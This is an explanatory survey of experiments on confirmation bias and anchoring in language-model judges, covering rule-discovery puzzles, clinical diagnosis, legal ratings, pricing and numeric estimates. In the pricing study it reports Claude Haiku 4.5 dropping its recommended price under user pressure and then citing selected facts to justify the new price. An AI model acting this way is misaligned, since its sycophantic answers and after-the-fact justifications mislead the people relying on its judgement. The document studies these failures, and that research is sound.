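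The two larger models did better with reasoning on because they made more progress after their first guess, even though the first guess itself was right less often. Testing added 10 percentage points to the 32B model's success rate without reasoning and 26 points with it. Reasoning probably helped the models draw conclusions from the answers they got. A model that compares all its earlier triples can notice that a different rule also fits them, even if it chose every triple to confirm its current guess.

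The ratio is also a rough measure. An unsolved episode contributes 45 tests, while a solved one contributes only the tests before the solution. For Qwen3-32B with reasoning, about 86% of the counted tests came from unsolved episodes, so the ratio mostly describes the model's behaviour in those episodes. Some incompatible tests may also be failed attempts to propose a triple that fits the model's guess. Models that answer without reasoning probably make more of these errors, which would inflate their ratios.

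The results for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model also made by Alibaba, suggest that the prompts help in ways besides changing the ratio. Think-in-Opposites raised the model's success rate from 50% to 59%, while the ratio barely changed, from 0.36 to 0.37. Dual-Goal more than doubled the ratio, to 0.81, and raised the success rate to 58%. Think-in-Opposites also includes instructions for interpreting each answer, which could help even if the model proposes the same kinds of triples as before.

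In a further experiment, the researchers gave the three Qwen3 models with reasoning a list of possible rules, said that all were equally likely, and allowed only four tests. Without a special prompt, the ratios were between 0.55 and 1.00, far higher than in the main experiment. The shorter episodes may explain some of this increase, and seeing a list of alternatives may also have led the models to look for tests that separate them. Think-in-Opposites roughly doubled the ratio for the two larger models, but their success rates hardly changed (79% with and without it for the 14B model, and from 77% to 79% for the 32B model).

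### Training the habit into a model

A prompt only helps when someone includes it, so Jhaveri and colleagues tried to make its effect permanent by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on new examples. They ran a model with the Think-in-Opposites prompt on a separate set of rules and collected 72,000 of its test turns, including the reasoning. They then removed the Think-in-Opposites instructions and trained a model to produce the same responses from the ordinary prompt.

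After training on its own outputs, Qwen3-32B found the hidden rule in 64% of test episodes without the special prompt, up from 41% and slightly above the 61% it had reached with the prompt. The 8B model rose from 21% to 35% when trained on its own outputs, and to 59% when trained on the 32B model's. However, much of the rise to 59% came from copying a more capable model. Training the 8B model on the 32B model's ordinary outputs, which didn't use thinking in opposites, raised it to 44% without significantly changing its ratio.

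The training and test rules were also similar. The models trained on "ascending", "at least one even number" and "all end with 6", and the test set included "descending", "at least one odd number" and "all end with 1". The models may have learned which kinds of rule to expect as well as how to test them.

Transfer to a different task is more convincing. In the Blicket test, which psychologists devised to study causal reasoning in children, certain objects turn on a machine. The player must find out which objects matter and whether the machine needs any, all or exactly one of them. The fine-tuned 32B model solved 77% of 192 puzzles, up from 57% before training. The original model solved 86% when given a version of the Think-in-Opposites prompt. The 8B model trained on its own outputs barely improved, from 32% to 34%.

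The researchers also gave the models competition mathematics problems, told them when an answer was wrong, and allowed up to five more attempts. On AIME 2025 (problems from an American high-school competition), the fine-tuned 8B model eventually solved 60%, compared with 33% for the original. The 32B model's gain, from 73% to 80%, could easily be chance. These results are weak evidence about confirmation bias because the models were told when they were wrong, and finding that out is the hard part of Wason's task. Oddly, the 8B model improved on mathematics but not on the Blicket test, which is much closer to what it had practised. The researchers compared the fine-tuned models only with the originals, so the extra training may have helped for reasons unrelated to thinking in opposites.

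### When confirming tests are sound

Klayman and Ha doubt that preferring to test cases that fit one's guess is a bias. They call it a positive test strategy and show that whether it works depends on how the guess relates to the true rule. The table shows this for someone whose guess is "increasing by two".

| True rule | Tests that fit the guess | Tests that break the guess |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (the guess is too narrow) | Always yes, so they can't refute it | 2, 4, 7 gets a yes and refutes it |
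| Three even numbers (the two overlap) | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and refutes it | 4, 6, 2 gets a yes and refutes it |
| Consecutive even numbers (the guess is too broad) | 1, 3, 5 gets a no and refutes it | Always no, so they can't refute it |

Wason chose a rule so broad that the obvious guesses would be too narrow. In the last row of the table, his advice would backfire, because a student who ran only incompatible tests would never discover the mistake. Similarly, if an agentic judge in an audit guesses that every claim with a missing receipt is fraudulent, and only a few of them are, the quickest way to find out is to run a compatible test by investigating some claims with missing receipts.

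Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge the objection and reply that their hidden rules are generally broad, which is only partly true. "At least one odd number" fits seven in eight of the triples they allowed, but "all cubes" fits only about one in 11,000. Suppose the starting triple is −27, 8, 27 and the model guesses "exactly two odd numbers". If the true rule is "at least one odd number", the guess is too narrow and only an incompatible test such as 1, 3, 5 can refute it. If the true rule is "all cubes", a compatible test such as 1, 2, 3 refutes the guess, but the ratio would count that test as a sign of confirmation bias.

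Their results by type of rule fit the objection well. In the six settings with reasoning and no special prompt, success averaged 65% on rules about number properties, many of which are narrow ("all cubes", "all prime numbers"), but 14% on rules about signs, such as "all positive", which fits one triple in eight. Dual-Goal raised success on the sign rules to 72% and lowered it on the number-property rules to 57%, roughly as expected if encouraging incompatible tests helps mainly with broad rules. The comparison isn't clean, because a triple of cubes also strongly suggests its rule, and some of the number-property rules are broad.

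The objection does not affect the success rates, which show that most of the reasoning models searched better with the prompts, but it does mean that a low ratio alone does not prove bias. A judge with tools should identify which result would disprove its suspicion, then run a check that could produce that result, even if the check looks like an attempt at confirmation.

### Diagnosis over three rounds

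Medical diagnosis is closer than rule puzzles to the work people want agentic judges to do. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 invented cases, nearly all blood cancers. Each case had three rounds: an outpatient visit, a hospital work-up, and a final stage when detailed genetic results became available. In each round the model could request one piece of information at a time, or stop and commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan.

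The models made fewer requests each round, averaging 7.5, then 4.2, then 1.8. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, which contained the genetic results that treatment often depends on. One case involved a 32-year-old woman with lymphoma. The reasoning trace of OpenAI's small model GPT-OSS 20B mentioned a genetic test that could reveal a more aggressive form needing stronger treatment, but the model did not request the test. It assumed she had the ordinary form and chose the standard treatment, although she had the aggressive one. This is very close to the failure of Wason's students, except that the model had already identified the test that could prove it wrong.

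The researchers also report "pronounced diagnostic anchoring", meaning that models stayed with their first diagnosis. They could follow 630 pairs of a model and a case from the first round to the last:

| First-round diagnosis | Fully correct in round three | Not fully correct in round three |
|---|---|---|
| Fully correct (307) | 151 | 156 |
| Not fully correct (323) | 111 | 212 |

Of the diagnoses that began with an error, 66% still had one at the end. This is weaker evidence of anchoring than it seems, because a partly correct diagnosis counted as incorrect and the standard rose with each round. In one case, "acute leukaemia" was enough in the first round, but the third required the subtype and the fact that the disease had returned after a transplant. A model could therefore move from a vague diagnosis to a nearly complete one and still be marked wrong. Of the diagnoses that began correct,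 51% were also marked incorrect at the end, which anchoring on a wrong idea can't explain. Some of the 15-point gap between the two groups must also reflect hard cases and weak models.

The models differed greatly in how often they corrected a flawed first diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its own, Claude Opus 4.6 seven of eight, Qwen3 Next 80B one of 14, and Gemini 3.1 Pro none of nine.

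There is little direct evidence of anchoring in the reasoning traces. The appendix prints five excerpts labelled as anchoring, from three models, and only one describes a diagnosis that the model kept through all three rounds. Qwen3 Next 80B focused on a 56-year-old transplant patient's lung infection and missed the return of her bone marrow disease. The patient did have an infection, so the model's mistake was to stop at the first explanation that fitted. In another excerpt, a model's trace includes the graders' verdict that its earlier diagnosis was partly correct, but then treats the diagnosis as correct. This model may have kept its diagnosis because of the grade.

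The appendix also includes three excerpts labelled as confirmation bias, but two of them end in the correct diagnosis. In one of those two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandons its first idea after seeing a genetic result. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned the labels, and the researchers checked a random sample of 50 of the 1,008 evaluations.

The decline in requests is much better documented. Models that obtained more of the available information were more accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.69 across the 32 models. This doesn't prove that asking more questions would have made the weaker models accurate, since a better model may both ask more and interpret the answers better. A good search also isn't always enough. When Brown and colleagues gave agentic judges a false note, some ran the right checks but still deferred to the note.

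## Weighing evidence after forming a suspicion

An LLM judge can gather all the right evidence and still weigh it unfairly. Biased weighing means that an item of evidence moves the judgement less when it contradicts the judge's current view than an equally strong item moves it when it agrees. Bayes' rule with one extra exponent makes this exact:

odds after = odds before × (likelihood ratio)^w

An unbiased judge gives every item of evidence a weight of w = 1. A judge with confirmation bias gives a lower w to items that contradict its current view than to items that support it.

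Suppose the two restaurant bills in the expense file are together three times as likely if the contractor is cheating, and the client's letter is three times as likely if the contractor is honest. Starting from even odds, the bills and the letter cancel out, and the probability of fraud is 50%. A judge that gives half weight (w = 0.5) to items that contradict its current leaning gets a different answer. If it reads the bills first, the odds of fraud rise to 3 to 1, and the letter then divides them by √3 instead of 3, which leaves 1.73 to 1, or 63%. If it reads the letter first, it ends at 37%, so the reading order determines whether it considers fraud more likely than not.

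In a real file the items usually depend on each other. A judge that already knows about the two client dinners should find two bills on one date unremarkable, while a judge that hasn't reached the letter yet should find them suspicious. So the strength of each item can change with the order, but their combined strength can't, because under either hypothesis:

P(bills) × P(letter | bills) = P(letter) × P(bills | letter)

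Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, use this identity to argue that a rational judge's final verdict should not depend on the order of the evidence or on whether the judge has already committed to a view. If the judge writes "probably fraudulent" after reading the bills, that remark is based entirely on the bills, so it adds no new evidence.

A judge can give contrary evidence its full weight and still keep its verdict, though. If the odds of fraud are already 99 to 1, the letter should reduce them to 33 to 1, which lowers the probability only from 99% to 97%. An experiment that only counts changed verdicts therefore can't distinguish a biased judge from one that had good reason to be confident.

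### Past decisions in a 2024 benchmark

Malberg and colleagues included an early test of this kind among the 30 biases in their benchmark. The model reads a proposal of its own together with arguments against it. One version of the prompt states that the model has not decided yet, and the other that it has already decided. The model then chooses how many of the arguments are relevant, on a scale from 0% to 100%. In its simplest form, the score is:

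score = (share before deciding − share after deciding) / larger of the two shares

A model scores 0.25 if it labels 80% of the objections as relevant before the decision and 60% afterwards. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, averaged 0.00.

This design can show whether merely stating that a decision has been made changes how a model treats objections. Because the experimenters assign the decision, the results don't show how a model treats evidence against a view it reached by itself. The design also includes no arguments for the proposal to compare with the objections. Even a positive score wouldn't necessarily indicate bias, since objections really do matter less once a decision is final.

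The benchmark's test for conservatism, or revising one's beliefs too little, is closer to the definition above. The model reads three points in favour of option A, then a statement that A is clearly better, then three points in favour of option B. A second version swaps the options, so any real difference in their merits cancels out. A model that prefers whichever option came first is giving the later evidence too little weight. GPT-4o scored 0.33 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the prompt again supplies the conclusion, so the model may have been following that statement rather than defending its own view.

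### Conclusions that new facts can defeat

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tests models that have first formed their own view. It uses defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds until a new fact defeats it. For example, if kitylus are normally atool and Deraw is a kitylu, the model should conclude that Deraw is atool. If it then learns that Deraw is an exception, it should conclude that Deraw is not atool. The words are meaningless so that the model can't answer from memory, as it could if asked whether penguins fly.

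Each conversation begins with background rules and a hypothesis. New facts follow one at a time, and after each one the model outputs whether the hypothesis holds (yes, no or unknown). A program applies the rules to compute the correct answer at every step. Some conversations use default rules like the one above, and others use inheritance, in which a property passes down a hierarchy of categories unless something blocks it. The main set contains 900 conversations with 18,390 questions.

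The measure of confirmation bias covers the steps at which the model has just answered yes:

BiasGap = accuracy when the new fact supports the hypothesis − accuracy when it defeats it

Sadhu and colleagues tested nine models, one of them both with and without extended reasoning (a long reasoning trace before the answer). The gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. The count apparently omits GPT-5-mini on inheritance, where the gap was close to zero. The sizes vary enormously:

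| Model | BiasGap, default rules | BiasGap, inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.22 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

On default rules, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer only 3.5% of the time when given a fact that defeated its conclusion. At the other extreme, the gap for Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning on default rules is one of the 17 statistically significant results but is too small to matter.

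A model can get a large BiasGap without weighing evidence in a biased way. The correct answer after a supporting fact is still yes, so a model that repeats its earlier answer, or says yes to everything, scores 100% on supporting facts and 0% on defeating ones, which gives the maximum gap of 1. Telling these two behaviours apart would also require facts that change the correct answer from no to yes. A model that missed those as often as it missed defeating facts would be holding on to its current view, while one that handled them well would just be leaning towards yes. GPT-5.1's much smaller gap on inheritance does show that it wasn't saying yes to everything.

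### Calling a fact "weakening" and keeping the conclusion

In the conversations with default rules, each model also had to label each new fact as strengthening the hypothesis, weakening it or having no effect. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening, but gave the right conclusion after only 20.3% of them. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%. Sadhu and colleagues attribute the wrong conclusions to a failure to revise the belief, not a failure to understand the fact.

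That is probably too generous to Llama-3.1-70B. The model also labelled 83.9% of facts as "weakening" when they sounded negative but had no effect, because the hypothesis was already defeated. It labelled the two kinds of fact almost identically, so it may well have been reacting to words such as "not". Also, in ordinary English a fact can weaken a case without overturning it, so a model using the word this way could answer "weakened, but still yes" without contradicting itself.

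The order of the two questions mattered a great deal. Normally the model gave its conclusion first and the label second. When the researchers reversed this, Gemma-4-31B's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97.0% to 26.4%, and Qwen3-32B's fell from 80.3% to 41.4%. Most of the models tested this way also revised their conclusions less often. Qwen3-32B's gap grew from 0.67 to 0.82, and another Gemma model that had shown no gap now had one of 0.26. Asking a model to say whether a fact weakens the case before it decides sounds like an obvious remedy, but it may make the model's judgements worse.

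Errors on single facts did not always persist. When the correct answer changed during a conversation, GPT-5-mini kept its initial answer in only 2% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning.

### The order of evidence in criminal cases

Bessis and colleagues found that language models rated defendants as guiltier when the incriminating evidence came last, the opposite of what we would expect if first impressions dominated their judgements. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and asked for a guilt rating from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). They varied which part came first, and in roughly half the trials the model also rated guilt after the first part. Each model completed 720 trials. The human ratings used for comparison come from an earlier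 study of Polish judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and laypeople.

| | One rating, incriminating part first | One rating, incriminating part last | Two ratings, incriminating part first | Two ratings, incriminating part last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 4.24 | 6.04 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 4.75 | 5.35 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 4.00 | 5.77 |

In every pair, the final rating is higher when the incriminating part comes last. This recency effect is as much an error as clinging to a first impression would be, because the order of the evidence shouldn't affect the rating. The effect was far weaker in GPT-5.2 than in GPT-4o.

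Asking for an extra rating after the first part of the evidence tests commitment more directly. If judges defend their earlier ratings, the extra rating should move their final ratings closer to the first part. In people, it instead made the last part count for more. With the extra rating, GPT-4o's final ratings were higher in both orders, by 0.70 points when the incriminating part came first and by 1.27 when it came last. Defending an earlier rating could explain the first increase but not the second, because the exonerating part had presumably just led to a low rating. GPT-5.2's final ratings were higher only when the incriminating part came last.

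So the study doesn't support the idea that stating an early view entrenches it. It also doesn't explain why GPT-4o's final rating rose, because it didn't include a neutral intermediate question. If a question about, say, the date of the offence also raised the final rating, the cause would be the interruption rather than the judgement of guilt.

The researchers also tried three changes to the instructions. They told the model to act as an impartial legal expert, to take its time and reason carefully, or to reason carefully and also be ready to justify its rating from the case description. The careful-reasoning prompt reduced GPT-4o's order effect by 0.32 points, from about 1.5. The justification prompt nearly doubled GPT-5.2's order effect, increasing it by 0.39 points. Both the expert and the justification prompts made GPT-5.2's extra rating matter more. None of the prompts removed the order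 effect from either model. The response format limited how much the prompts could help, though, because the model had to reply with only a number and couldn't write out its reasoning.

### Early impressions in simulated jurors

Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, reports what looks like better evidence that first impressions persist. Twenty models played American jurors of different political leanings in 500 invented criminal cases, with and without a courtroom statement by the defendant. Adding the statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. Wu speaks of "sticky early impressions" and compares the result to research on human juries, in which most jurors make up their minds early.

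The comparison is loose because the verdicts with and without the statement appear to come from separate runs, so the model that read the statement had no earlier verdict to stick to. An unchanged verdict shows only that the statement made no difference, which is often appropriate, since an emotional appeal may contain little evidence. When the statement did make a difference, it usually hurt the defendant. Average severity rose in 15 of the 20 models, and some simulated jurors who would have acquitted without the statement convicted after treating its expressions of regret as an admission.

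An experiment could test the effect of early impressions by asking one group of model jurors for a verdict, showing them the statement in the same conversation and asking again. A second group would read everything before giving any verdict. If the first group's final verdicts were closer to its initial ones than the second group's were, giving an early verdict would have influenced the final one.

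### A price suggested after the model has answered

*Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, by Cohen and Hage-Youssef, tested models that had already given an answer, and found that one of them gave it up almost at once. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to price a premium T-shirt that costs $12 to make. With no outside suggestion, the models recommended median prices of $65 and $58. The researchers then mentioned a price supposedly suggested by someone else, such as an intern, a manager or the consulting firm McKinsey. They did this either before the model answered or afterwards, in a message that began "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" If the model kept its own price, they sent up to four more messages pressing for the suggested one.

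The table shows how often Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended exactly the suggested price.

| Suggested price | Suggested before the answer | After one challenge | After up to five challenges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0% | 0% | 13% |
| $30 | 3% | 84% | 100% |
| $52 | 23% | 100% | 100% |
| $78 | 15% | 98% | 100% |
| $100 | 0% | 64% | 99% |
| $160 | 0% | 13% | 83% |

GPT-5.4 Mini was much steadier. One challenge made it adopt a price 20% above its usual one in 32% of conversations and a price 20% below it in 26%. It never adopted $10 or $160.

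Cohen and Hage-Youssef call the whole effect confirmation bias, using the broad definition from *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE*, which also covers sycophancy. The effect does not fit this section's narrower definition well. A model that favoured evidence for its current view would defend its $65 figure, but Haiku abandoned it without new evidence about the shirt. Haiku's behaviour is closer to what Kawada and Kellis measured, where models gave too little weight to their own earlier leaning.

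When the suggestion came first, Haiku seems to have partly anchored on it and partly used it as a reasonable hint. Suggestions of $52 and $78 moved its average a little under halfway towards them. A suggestion of $52 lowered the average by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey, which makes sense if consultants know more about prices than interns do.

Agreement with the user best explains how Haiku responded after the user questioned its answer. Anchoring does not explain it, because an anchor usually moves an estimate only part of the way towards it, and at the higher prices Haiku almost always either adopted the suggestion exactly or stayed within $2 of its original price. Trust in the source doesn't explain it well either, because Haiku adopted an intern's suggestion of $52 in 99% of conversations. GPT-5.4 Mini's behaviour looks more like ordinary updating,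 since it adopted the equivalent price from McKinsey 63% of the time and from an intern only 4%.

The reasons Haiku gave afterwards show something like confirmation bias. In one conversation, it first recommended $48 as a competitive launch price. After hearing that an intern preferred $160, it recommended $160 and cited the cotton, the certification and the European production as signs of a luxury product. The brief had included those facts from the start, and Haiku now selected facts from it that suited the new conclusion.

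The experiment lacks the control that would settle the matter. Every challenge repeated the suggested price, so nobody can tell whether the question or the number changed the answer. A follow-up study could send one of these messages after the model's first answer:

| Second message | If anchoring is the cause | If agreement with the user is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" with no price | The price stays about the same | The price often changes, in no fixed direction |
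| The price, in a note the user doesn't endorse, with no challenge | The price moves part of the way | The price stays about the same |
| The challenge and the price together | The price moves part of the way | The model adopts the suggested price |

Testing for biased weighing would require giving the model new evidence. After the model has argued for a high price, one message might report a competitor's success at a higher price and another an equally informative success at a lower one. A researcher could then measure whether the lower-price report changed the model's view less than the higher-price report did.

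### Whether reasoning corrects a first view or defends it

A reasoning trace gives a judge room to reconsider its first view, but also room to build a case for it. Wan and colleagues tried to find out which happens by splitting the process into two stages:

P(reasons and answer | question) = P(reasons | question) × P(answer | question, reasons)

A first view can affect either stage. The researchers had three small models answer multiple-choice questions directly, then let them reason and answer again. A model's first view counted as strong if its direct answer put nearly all the probability on one option.

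Models mostly kept the answers they initially favoured strongly, even when those answers were wrong. The most detailed analysis covers Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. When the model strongly favoured an answer at the start, it reasoned more briefly, spent less of its reasoning rejecting the other options and more often ended up supporting its original answer. Its final answer also depended less on the quality of its reasoning. This is a problem when the original answer is wrong, because reasoning did little to correct the model's confident errors.

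In the most telling experiment, Wan and colleagues gave one model's reasons to a second model, using questions on which the second model's initial view disagreed with the answer those reasons supported. On the common-sense questions, models with weak initial views followed the reasons in 78% and 83% of cases, while models with strong views did so in only about half. Since the second model had not written the reasons, its initial view must have affected how it used them. It may still have been right not to follow them, because the reasons only had to be sufficient to support an answer, and that answer could be wrong. As with the 99-to-1 odds above, a confident model needs stronger evidence to change its answer even if it weighs all the evidence fairly.

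Reasoning helped much more with mathematics than with common-sense questions. OLMo2-7B's accuracy on algebra problems rose from 24% to 53%, while Mistral-7B's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 71% to 69%. Wan and colleagues attribute such differences to the larger role that prior beliefs play in common-sense questions. It probably also matters that the direct answers to the algebra problems were little better than guesses, so the models had hardly any initial view that could bias their reasoning. Supplying the relevant facts for a set of yes-or-no questions increased the gain from reasoning from 4 to 7 percentage points for Mistral-7B and from 3 to 6 for Llama3-8B, but slightly reduced it for OLMo2-7B.

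These models had seven or eight billion parameters and reasoned once, briefly, when prompted. Newer models are trained to reason at length and can change course partway through. In the experiment by Sadhu and colleagues, turning on extended reasoning removed nearly all of Qwen3-32B's BiasGap on default rules and most of it on inheritance. This is the strongest evidence that a reasoning trace can correct a first view, since the model was otherwise the same. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers and still had a large gap on default rules. The experiment included no other reasoning models, so it can't show which of the two results is typical.

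## Anchoring on numbers and earlier judgements

In those experiments, models mostly kept or dropped their own views. A prompt can also give an LLM judge a number or somebody else's decision as a starting point. Suppose the judge has to score the contractor's expense file for risk from 0 to 100, and the prompt contains the number 85. How the judge should respond depends on where the number came from.

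| Source of the 85 | What it is evidence of | What a sound judge does |
|---|---|---|
| The last two digits of the file's reference number | Nothing | Gives the score it would have given anyway |
| A previous reviewer's score for this file | The risk of this file, if the reviewer is any good | Moves part of the way towards 85 |
| The department's scores for several other files | How the department uses its scale | Compares the files, and scores this one higher or lower accordingly |

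The adjustment for the reviewer's score has a simple form:

final score = own score + w × (earlier score − own score)

If the judge and the reviewer are equally accurate and make independent errors, the best weight w for the reviewer's score is 0.5. It is lower if the reviewer is less accurate, and 0 if the score was picked at random. For any w above 0, the judge should adjust more when the gap between the scores is larger. With w at 0.5, a judge whose own score is 40 should move up 22.5 points if the reviewer gives an 85, but only 2.5 points if the reviewer gives a 45. The anchoring index estimates w because it divides the change in the answer by the change in the anchor.

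Scores for other files can also be useful. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a method that deliberately anchors the judge by showing it one scored example from the same category before each new item, so that it uses the scale more consistently.

### Forecasts and opposed hints

Lou and Sun (2024) ran one of the first large tests in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. They took 62 questions from the forecasting game that Yasseri and Reher had studied, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o one reference figure, such as the previous Sunday's temperature, and then either a low or a high hint. Some hints were facts and others were predictions attributed to an expert from the game. GPT-4's average anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the human players.

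GPT-4 followed the predictions especially closely. It practically copied them on four of the 12 questions that used them, where the gap between its two answers was within 1% of the gap between the two predictions. That may be sensible for a model that knows little about next Sunday's weather, but it is harder to defend when the prompt tells the model to ignore the prediction. Lou and Sun also tried that instruction. On one question with predictions eight units apart, GPT-4o's answers were 7.86 apart without the instruction and 8.00 apart with it. Prompts to reason step by step, to state general principles first or to reflect on the answer did not reliably help either.

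Showing GPT-4 both predictions at once looked more promising. The table gives its average answers to four of the questions. (The single-prediction answers come from the step-by-step prompt.)

| Neither prediction | First prediction only | Second prediction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 75.7 | 60.9 | 68.5 |
| 3,078 | 2,695 | 3,738 | 3,078 |
| 16 | 19.5 | 22.8 | 22 |
| 6 | 9 | 11.7 | 10 |

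In the first two rows, one prediction was above GPT-4's original answer and the other was below it, and their effects cancelled out. In the last two rows, both predictions were above the original answer, and GPT-4's new answer fell between them, well above the original. It seems to have roughly averaged the numbers it was shown. Opposed anchors therefore help only someone who already knows roughly where the right answer lies and can put one on each side of it. The answers in the first column may also be anchored, because those prompts still included the reference figure.

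### Synthetic questions

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, wanted questions that models could not answer from memory. (This is a different team from the one behind *CogBias*.) They had DeepSeek-R1 draft questions, then filtered them by hand and looked up the true values. Sixty questions follow the format of the wheel experiment. For example, the model first says whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then estimates the number. The other 40 put an unrelated statement before the question. In one, the model reads "The slot machine stopped on 114" and then has to estimate the weight of a pelican.

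For the first format, the researchers asked each question 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. They counted a question as anchored if the two sets of answers differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. For the second format they compared answers with and without the unrelated number:

relative error = mean of |answer with the number − answer without it| / answer without it

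A question counted as anchored if the difference was significant and the relative error was above 0.2. The table shows the share of anchored questions for five of the 11 models.

| Model | Higher-or-lower question first | Unrelated number first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 48% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B (reasoning) | 33% | 5% |

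The second column measures something broader than anchoring. The relative error ignores direction, so a question could count as anchored even if the answers moved away from the number on the slot machine. Ordinary randomness between runs also increases the error, which probably makes the smallest models look worse. The first column's weakness is that the anchors lay between half and twice the true value, so staying near them was a good strategy for a model that didn't know the answer.

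Huang and colleagues also looked for the effect inside Llama-3.1-8B, which processes text in 32 successive layers. They used a method called causal tracing on ten anchored questions:

1. Run the model normally and save its activations (the numbers it computes for each word at each layer).
2. Run it again with random noise added to the anchor and other important words, which changes the answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore the saved activation for one word at one layer, and measure how far the answer returns to normal.

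The measure compares the probabilities that the model gives to possible answers in each run:

recovery = D(normal, noisy) − D(normal, restored)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Restoring the anchor, or the words "higher" and "lower", had an effect only before the middle layers. The researchers conclude that anchoring is shallow and happens in the early layers.

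The measurements support a narrower conclusion, because as a model processes a prompt, it copies information from one word's position to others, including the position where the answer will appear. Once it has copied the anchor, restoring the activations at the anchor's original position has little effect, even if the number still influences every later layer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) extends this work by tracing connections between the model's components instead of single activations.

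### Whether more reasoning helps

The two reasoning models in the study by Huang and colleagues were anchored on the smallest shares of questions overall, 22% for Qwen3-235B and 25% for DeepSeek-R1. But GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, was close behind at 27%. The reasoning models were also far larger than most of the others, so the ranking is weak evidence that reasoning itself reduces anchoring.

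Adding reasoning to the same model is a better test. Huang and colleagues wrote a prompt that told the model to set its own criteria for the answer as if it had seen no reference value, reason briefly, and then answer. On the higher-or-lower questions, the prompt cut the share of anchored answers from 38% to 19% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 34% for Qwen2.5-7B. On questions with an unrelated number, the share rose from 29% to 33% for Llama and from 35% to 50% for Qwen. A plain request to think carefully did not reduce the overall share in either model. Giving Llama background facts raised its share on the unrelated-number questions from 29% to 62%, perhaps because the facts could contain numbers of their own, as the paper's one example does (27.8 million UK households).

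Results for newer models are less encouraging. Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, ran 30 of the paired scenarios by Malberg and colleagues on seven models and recorded how many tokens each model used for reasoning. Anchors moved answers in the expected direction in all seven models, by an average of 16% of the length of the scale. The clearest comparison was within Claude Haiku 4.5, whose reasoning could be switched off or allowed to run to several hundred tokens. Its overall bias stayed about the same, and anchoring did not detectably fall with more reasoning in any of the tests. An instruction to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring on all five anchoring scenarios, but by less than a tenth (p = .057). With only five scenarios, Kraishan could easily have missed a modest benefit from reasoning.

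### Dice and random-number generators

Strong recent models mostly resist numbers that are openly random. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) gave models an anchor that was 1.5 times too high or too low, and described it as either the output of an unrelated random-number generator or a figure from a reliable source. When the anchor was described as random, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small anchoring indices, and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an index of 0.04. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of 0.95, which means it nearly repeated the anchor. Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one reduced Qwen3-8B's index to 0.34 but raised gpt-oss-120b's to 0.20.

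Some of this resistance may come from the model's existing knowledge. Jhang found in preliminary tests that GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions, and a model that can recall a quantity can ignore a wrong figure from any source. Confidence seems to matter more than accuracy. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* cites work by Owusu and Feldman, who found that models can resist anchors when they are confident but wrong, and shift towards them when they are right but unsure. Assessments such as "how suspicious is this file?" have no memorised answer to recall, so good results on factual questions may not carry over to them.

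Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested anchoring in Jev, a model that returns scores and probabilities instead of text. They told it the sum of two dice, then asked it to sentence a shoplifter on a scale from 3 to 9 months. Across 5,500 responses, the average sentence was 6.34 months when the dice showed 2 and 6.81 months when they showed 12. The case was always the same, so this difference is an error, though a small one. In the 2006 study that inspired the test, people gave 5.28 months after a dice sum of 3 and 7.81 after a 9, an anchoring index of 0.42. Jev's index for the same two sums was 0.05.

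Jev may be less resistant to anchoring than that result suggests. Its "sentence" is an average of the points on the scale, weighted by the probability it gives each one. If it spread its probability evenly, the average would be 6 months whatever the dice showed. Jev's confidence never rose above 18% on average and was below 1% when the dice summed to 12, so its probabilities were widely spread. The average might therefore move only slightly even if the dice affected the model a good deal. Sentences also fell as the sum increased from 2 to 4 before they began to rise, and the test used only one case.

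### An earlier score for the same text

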